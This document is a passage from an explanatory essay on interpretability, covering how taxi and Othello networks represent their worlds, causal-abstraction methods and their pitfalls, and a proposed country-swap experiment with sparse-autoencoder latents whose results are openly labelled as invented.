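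To check that the network uses these directions, they tried to move the taxi. They picked two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the activation **h** at layer 11 to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_T - 1.5\,\mathbf{u}_X$$

where **u** is the direction for an intersection. If the network now treats the taxi as being at *T*, its next move should be the one that leads from *T* to the destination. This happened in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0% when they used the directions of random intersections and never when they made no edit. They had used the same 200 scenes to choose the layer and the strength of the edit, which flatters the result slightly. But in a larger test with nearly 25,000 scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

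To test whether the network had also learned how streets connect the intersections, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested, and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, probes trained on ordinary rides predicted the next intersection correctly in 89.2% of cases, even for starting intersections left out of their training.

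This is close to what step 4 of the argument requires. On the real map, a move east leads from one intersection to another, and when the network processes a move, its state changes from the one for the first intersection to the one for the next.

The network also represents the direction of the destination as a circle in its activations. With the plane containing this circle removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane instead made no difference. So the network uses separate information to follow streets and to choose among them.

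The most map-like result came from a linear readout that predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections, explaining 98.8% of the variance. But a readout from a network with random weights also explained about half of the variance, and the researchers didn't show that the trained network uses this layout. As with maps of cities in language models, being able to read coordinates from activations is much weaker evidence of a world model than the tests of position and streets.

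### How a good map produced impossible routes

Interference between overlapping directions explains the impossible streets. The directions for the intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, and each is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. A strong signal for the true intersection therefore also produces weaker readings for many others, and noise adds to all of these readings.

If the true intersection has a signal of 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals, a wrong intersection whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the true one's would have a signal of 193. Noise would have to add 316 to make the wrong signal stronger. If the true signal falls to 244, the wrong one falls to 93, and noise needs to add only 151. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60, the first error would happen less than once in a million readings,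 and the second about once in 160. There are thousands of wrong intersections, so at the lower strength one of them could quite often have a stronger signal than the true one.

These numbers are simplified but close to real ones. The researchers describe four kinds of failure. In one, a wrong intersection becomes the strongest, and the network makes a move that is legal there but impossible at the taxi's true position. The median signal in these failures was 244. In another kind, the true intersection stays strongest, but several wrong ones together add enough probability to an illegal move. Clearing the noise removed 80% of the probability on illegal moves in the first kind and 90% in the second.

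Confusing two intersections is usually harmless, because the network represents intersections that allow the same moves with similar directions. If it confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and it can recover its position from the states it stored at earlier moves. The network learns which moves are legal before it can distinguish individual intersections, so the grouping may be left over from that stage as well as useful.

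Vafa and colleagues happened to run their tests under conditions where the signal is weakest. Their starting points and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The signal drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the times a ride left the map. Even in the test, only 8.5% of rides included an impossible move. Drawing thousands of rides on top of each other makes the map look hopeless even when the error rate is small.

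The test with two routes to the same intersection is similarly misleading. It samples 30 continuations after one route and fails the network if it gives any move in them too low a probability after the other route. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the network's activations represented the correct intersection after both routes. The network made its errors later, in continuations that could be 80 moves long.

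Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the share of test rides without an impossible move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours from 63% to 72%. This confirms that weak signals cause some of the failures. But more than a quarter of the detours still failed, even with a correct map and a reinforced position, so a good map doesn't fully explain how the network navigates.

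The reinterpretation doesn't apply to every taxi network. The researchers could reliably read the position for only 12.7% of intersections in a network trained on shortest paths, and for 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied shortest paths. The original verdict looks about right for those networks. The championship version of OthelloGPT may be a similar case. Non-linear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares at its best layer, compared with 1.7% for the version trained on random games. We would need to trace its failures to tell whether it represents the board poorly or represents it decently but uses it unreliably.

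### What the taxi network says about dictionaries

The researchers found the directions in the taxi network by averaging, using labels for the intersection each taxi was at. They trained an SAE only for exploration. Some of its latents responded to the direction of the destination, which prompted the researchers to look for the compass, and they found it by averaging.

The result is good evidence that training on sequences can produce a structured world model, but it doesn't show that a researcher could have recovered the map from an SAE's dictionary. A dictionary with too few latents could well have learned one for each of the 104 groups of intersections that share the same legal moves. A researcher would then have found latents such as "can go north or east" and might have concluded that the network represents only which turns are allowed. Even a dictionary with one latent per intersection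 would identify the intersections but not the streets connecting them.

### From closed worlds to language

These experiments answer one version of the surface-statistics objection, which holds that training on sequences can't, in principle, make a network build and use an internal state that its text never mentions. The edited Othello boards are evidence that learning to predict the next token is enough to do this, at least sometimes.

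It's harder to say what these results imply about a model like Claude. Training strongly favored learning the structure of the small networks' worlds. OthelloGPT used its whole capacity for one game with a few fixed rules, and its 20 million training games contained only legal moves. Legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so tracking the board is a very good way to predict them. The next word of an ordinary sentence depends on topic, grammar, style and much else, and the state of the world may be only a small part of what determines it.

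The kind of training data also seems to matter a lot. Both the Othello and the taxi networks learned their worlds better from random moves than from purposeful ones. Random moves lead to unusual positions and cover every legal option, while experts and efficient drivers stay within a narrow range of situations where simpler patterns may predict the next move. People also write with a purpose, so human text might be more like the championship games. But a large language model's training text is far more varied than the roughly 140,000 championship games, and part of the difference in Othello may be due to the amount of data.

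In the board-game models, single SAE latents matched the properties of the game only about half as well as probes did, even though the world was small, the properties were known and there were many latents for each one. This is another reason not to conclude much from failing to find a latent for a given property in a language model.

The largest difference is that the text in these experiments always matches the world it describes. Every game follows the rules of Othello and every taxi ride follows real streets, so a network that tracks the world and one that tracks whatever best predicts the text would have the same internal state. Ordinary text doesn't always match the world, as in the example of Sydney and Canberra.

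## An experiment that could settle the question

In Othello, a short program can compute the true board, so researchers can edit a network's internal representation of the board and check whether its next moves are legal on the edited board. Doing the same with a language model's knowledge of countries takes more preparation, because researchers first have to write down what the model supposedly represents and decide which answers an edit should change.

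### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks. The researcher first writes a high-level model, which consists of a few variables and rules for computing them. An alignment then matches each variable to part of the network. To test the alignment, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the value of the part matched to one variable with the value that part has on another input, the source. This is called an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same replacement in the high-level model to predict what the network should output.

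Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has a variable *B*₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and a corresponding variable *B*₂ for the second pair. It answers yes when *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

Suppose the base is "circle, circle, square, triangle" and the source is "circle, square, star, star". The base has *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0, the source has *B*₁ = 0 and *B*₂ = 1, and the answer to both is no. Copying *B*₂ from the source into the base makes both variables 1, so the high-level model predicts yes. If the network now answers yes, it can't have copied that answer from the source.

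The alignment may have to recombine neurons. Suppose one neuron holds *B*₁ + *B*₂ and another holds *B*₁ − *B*₂. Their values are (1, 1) for the base and (1, −1) for the source. Copying the first neuron's value from the source changes nothing, and copying the second's turns the base into the source. But half the difference between the neurons is always *B*₂. Replacing that quantity and keeping *B*₁ gives (2, 0), which is what the network would hold if both pairs matched. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network like this. Researchers couldn't match the two variables to separate groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the activation space.

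Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the high-level model agree:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y^{\text{network}}_n = y^{\text{model}}_n\,\right]$$

Here *y*ₙ is the output after swap *n*, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the outputs agree on 83 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 0.83. Guessing would score about 0.5 on the shape task.

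### A flexible map can fit anything

A rotation is a limited way to recombine neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that if the alignment can use any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations and that, for each output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

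The proof works because each input has its own activation. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation and look up the value each variable should have. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination of values back into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network does little more than give each input a distinct activation.

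Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the earlier task in which a model names the person who receives something. Their high-level model has a variable for whether the giver was the first or second person named. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps became accurate at roughly the same time as the model learned the task.

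The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used new names, which suggests checking explanations against new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but argue that a good explanation should predict what a network does with inputs nobody has tried. To do that, the algorithm must use parts "native to how the system works". Li and colleagues, who defined world models, also want researchers to specify the class of simple functions beforehand.

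Sparse autoencoders have an advantage here because their training fixes the map from activations to latents before anyone picks a question. But the researcher still chooses which latents to swap, and with tens of thousands available, some set may work by chance.

### Connecting two unrelated directions

Simple maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that no competent model should use, one that makes the verb plural when the subject is a woman. They made Pythia-1B behave as if it had this variable, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

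For example, suppose the model uses two numbers, g and v. The number g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The number v is −2 for any singular subject, and the model writes a plural verb if v is above 1. Suppose also that the map's two variables are g and v − 2g. For "the man", these are −1 and 0. If we change the first variable to 1 and keep the second at 0, v becomes 2 and the model writes "are", because the map has connected two numbers that the model uses for different purposes.

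In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, later layers didn't use one of the two numbers, and the other was always zero in normal runs. Neither has to be true here, so looking for directions that later layers don't use won't find every case.

The same problem affected a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by carrying a 1. If it does, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which is 0, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The linear map made such changes with high accuracy. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal, but together these results make it doubtful that the model uses the carry variable.

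An SAE latent could have a similar fault, because it reads the activation with one set of weights and writes along a separate direction. Training discourages this fault, since the direction the latent writes must help reconstruct the activations it reads. However, the latent could still merge two directions that often occur together.

One successful swap with two possible outcomes is therefore weak evidence. An accidental connection is much less likely to give the right answers to several different questions, because each question needs a different change in the output.

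### Changing what the instructions mean

A probe can also compute something itself that researchers then credit to the network. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a network on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each program came after five examples of the grid before and after the program runs, and the text never included the steps in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the network wrote for new examples were correct.

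The researchers then trained probes to read, at each step, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes did fairly well, but the activations might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, and the probes could have learned to carry them out.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In the other, every instruction got a new meaning, such as "turn right" moving the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would be under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict those positions from the original activations. If the activations contained only a list of instructions, the new probes should be as accurate as the original ones.

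| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, which supports the view that the network itself tracks the robot. When the meanings of left and right were swapped, the drop was smaller for the more powerful probes, perhaps because they can convert the original position into the new one.

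The middle column is a fairer comparison than the last, even though the last looks most impressive. When all the meanings change, four of the five instructions turn the robot, compared with two originally, so its direction is harder to work out even from a perfect list. Exchanging left and right produces a mirror image, which should be just as easy to compute as the original. This comparison is still flawed, because the prompt shows where the robot ends up under the original meanings, and a network that had only stored this information could give the original probe an advantage.

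Jin and Rinard require that, in a control like this, the new meanings come from the existing set and the way instructions combine stays the same. Both conditions also apply to facts about countries.

### A proposal: swapping countries

All results of this proposed experiment are invented. Its high-level model takes a country and a question and looks up the answer in a table of 40 countries and 5 relations: language, currency, capital, neighbours and time zone. Every country in the table has a land border and a single time zone. Researchers leave out any fact that the unedited language model gets wrong.

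The prompts give a clue to the country without naming it, as in "Take the country that contains Kraków. Its capital is". The model first has to work out the country, as it worked out Texas from Dallas. If the prompt contained the word "Poland", swapping latents could amount to replacing one word with another, and every answer would naturally change.

The clue comes before the question because a language model reads from left to right. Its activations at the end of the clue can't depend on a question that it hasn't reached, so a swap can't succeed by copying the answer to that one question. The experiment has four steps:

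1. Use 10 countries to choose the layer and the number of latents to swap, then set those countries aside.
2. For each of the other 30, find latents that are active after two different clues. Keep the five whose swap best changes the answers about language and currency.
3. Fix that choice.
4. Swap countries in prompts with new clues, and ask about capitals, neighbours and time zones.

To swap Poland for Thailand, researchers take the five latents for each country as the set *S* and give all ten the values they have after a clue about Thailand:

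$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\sum_{i\in S}\bigl(f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}})-f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The high-level model predicts that the capital changes from Warsaw to Bangkok and the standard time zone from UTC+1 to UTC+7. When asked for a neighbouring country, the language model should name one that borders Thailand, such as Laos.

Thirty countries give 870 ordered pairs, which makes 2,610 swaps across three unseen relations. If the two countries share an answer in 210 of these, 2,400 informative swaps remain.

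A good swap should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test on facts about cities in which half the answers should change and half should stay the same. In this experiment, an equal number of prompts could also mention the country that contains Cusco and ask about that country instead. Researchers should report the two scores separately, because a swap that does nothing would score perfectly on the answers that should stay the same.

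### Comparisons and invented results

Replacing the entire activation at the end of the clue shows the most that any edit there can achieve. If even this fails, later layers are probably getting the country from somewhere else, such as the word "Kraków" itself, and the latents are not the cause of the failure.

Researchers can test whether the SAE was necessary by using mean-difference directions for each country, computed from the same clues. They can test whether the SAE's training mattered by using a dictionary with frozen random directions, provided they choose its latents the same way they chose the SAE's.

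Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the language model with shuffled weights. The copy can't answer questions, so its score should be close to zero. A high score would mean that the procedure itself was producing the answers, as the flexible maps did.

The word-association explanation needs a baseline of its own. This one leaves the activations alone and changes the probability *p*(*w*) of each possible answer *w* according to how often it occurs near each country's name:

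$$p'(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\left(\frac{P(w\mid \text{near “Thailand”})}{P(w\mid \text{near “Poland”})}\right)^{\beta}$$

Researchers choose β using the questions about language and currency. Suppose β = 1 and, before the change, "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.9 and "Bangkok" 0.0001. If "Bangkok" is 1,000 times as common near "Thailand" as near "Poland", and "Warsaw" is 1/500 as common, the score for "Bangkok" becomes 0.1 and the score for "Warsaw" 0.0018, so the answer changes to "Bangkok". For the time zone, "UTC+1" might start at 0.6 and "UTC+7" at 0.001. If "UTC+1" is half as common near "Thailand" and "UTC+7" is three times as common, their scores become 0.3 and 0.003, so the answer stays "UTC+1". Time zones are therefore a better test than capitals.

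The results might look like this:

| What researchers change | Capital | Neighbour | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mean-difference directions | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| SAE latents | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Latents of a frozen dictionary | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| SAE latents, shuffled weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word probabilities only | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

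The swaps all reuse the same 30 countries, so the 870 pairs aren't 870 independent results. If each country counts as one observation, the standard error can be as large as 0.09. The difference between the SAE latents and the mean-difference directions could easily be due to chance, but the SAE's lead over the frozen dictionary is much larger. With these results, SAE training would have found directions that affect several relations at once, although a researcher with labelled examples could have found equally good ones without an SAE.

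It also matters whether the answers change together. If the swaps succeeded independently for each relation, all three would work for about 16% of pairs (0.66 × 0.48 × 0.52). If one internal variable controlled all three, the figure could be as high as 48%. A result near 40% would suggest a shared variable, but could also mean that the latents work better for some countries than for others.

Jin and Rinard's control applies at step 2. Researchers scramble the table, choose the latents that best produce the false languages and currencies, and check whether those latents predict the false capitals. They need to scramble each relation separately, because if Thailand got all of Peru's facts, the procedure could succeed by picking the latents for Peru. If Thailand is instead assigned Spanish, the zloty and Nairobi, success on the unseen relations would mean that something was wrong with the procedure.

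### Necessity, normal range and unfamiliar questions

A successful swap shows that changing the latents can change the answers. To test whether the model normally relies on them, researchers would set the latents for Poland to their average over all the countries and ask the model about Poland. If the model does rely on them, accuracy should fall much further than after an equally large change in a random direction.

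Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test of this kind on sentences with two names. They replaced the SAE's whole reconstruction with the average activation but kept the part of the original activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the model still does the task, that part contains enough information to do it.

The swaps use values from real prompts, but ten normal values can still be abnormal in combination. *Parasite Features* suggests a check for this. Sutter and colleagues moved activations around the plane that their map had found and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine variable (whether the subject is singular or plural), activations from ordinary singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs. For the false carry variable, activations from ordinary sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change, whether or not the sums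 involved a carry. In the proposed experiment, activations from ordinary prompts about Thailand should lie where edits produce Thai answers.

Unfamiliar questions address a weakness in the word-count baseline. Many texts state a country's time zone, so a model could have memorised longer phrases that counts of word pairs miss. A prompt could instead describe a new game in which a country scores a point if it borders Laos, and ask whether the country that contains Kraków scores. After the swap from Poland to Thailand, the answer should change from no to yes. The training data is unlikely to link Thailand to points in this game.

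The model's mistakes allow a test that needs no editing. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: the state must carry the information, the system must use it, and the state must be able to get it wrong. Suppose a clue about Timbuktu leads the model to Niger instead of Mali. If one internal variable identifies the country, the latents for Niger should be active, and the model should give Niger's capital, neighbours and currency. A mixture of answers about the two countries would suggest separate associations.

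Finally, researchers should measure how much of the effect the latents explain. In the invented numbers, swapping the latents changes the time zone 52% of the time, and swapping the entire activation changes it 75% of the time, so the latents have 69% of the full effect. Researchers should also report how much of the activation the latents replace, because a set that replaces nearly all of it hasn't isolated anything. They should repeat the experiment with dictionaries of several sizes, since some latents depend on the dictionary's size.

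### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the *word statistics* hypothesis, a latent for Thailand makes words that often occur near "Thailand" more likely. Under the *passed-through structure* hypothesis, the latent only detects wording in the clue, and the network has carried that wording along without learning what it refers to. A *bag of local rules* would link each clue to its answer separately. A *partial world model* would have an internal state for the country that the network uses to answer many questions, though not all.

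| Hypothesis | New clues | Unseen relations | New rule in the prompt | Removing the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Work if the vocabulary is similar | Capitals change, time zones rarely do | Fails | Mostly makes associated words less likely |
| Passed-through structure | Fail | Fail with new clues | Fails | Has little effect with new clues |
| Bag of local rules | Some work | Some change, independently of each other | Usually fails | Harms some relations |
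| Partial world model | Most work | Most change together | Often works | Harms most relations |

The last two hypotheses are hard to tell apart, because a network can use local rules to build or read a shared state, as OthelloGPT does. The new rule is probably the best test, since a network can't have learned a separate link for a game it has never seen.

### Which parts researchers have already done

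The closest existing result is Anthropic's swap of France for China, in which one edit changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But the edit used directions from the Jacobian lens, not SAE latents. Beckmann and colleagues moved a taxi to another intersection in a network's internal representation and tested the streets that leave it, but that network was trained only on taxi rides.

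*RAVEL* (2024) provides much of the material for a test on places. It lists the country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent of 3,552 cities, and its data is split into training and test sets, so researchers can check whether a method works on new cases. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) applies a test of this kind to published SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues added the frozen dictionaries. But RAVEL tests changes to one fact at a time, whereas the proposed experiment would test whether changing the country also changes the facts that depend on it.

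None of these studies chooses SAE latents using some relations and then tests the same latents on other relations, comparing them with both a frozen dictionary and word counts. The tests with new rules and with the model's own mistakes would also be new for SAE latents that stand for countries.

If the SAE latents did no better than the frozen dictionary on unseen relations, or if their success disappeared with new clues, that would count heavily against the claim that SAE features reveal a structured world model. The sceptical view would be hard to defend if the latents changed the model's answers about time zones and its answers under new rules, and if removing them made those same answers worse. A sceptic could still say that the model represents what people write about Thailand rather than Thailand itself, but that is a much weaker claim than that it only tracks which words go together.

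If the mean-difference directions succeeded where the latents failed, that would be evidence that the model has a structured representation of countries and that the SAE failed to isolate it. If only swapping the entire activation worked, the model might represent the country in a form that neither method captures, such as a curve or a combination of many weak directions.
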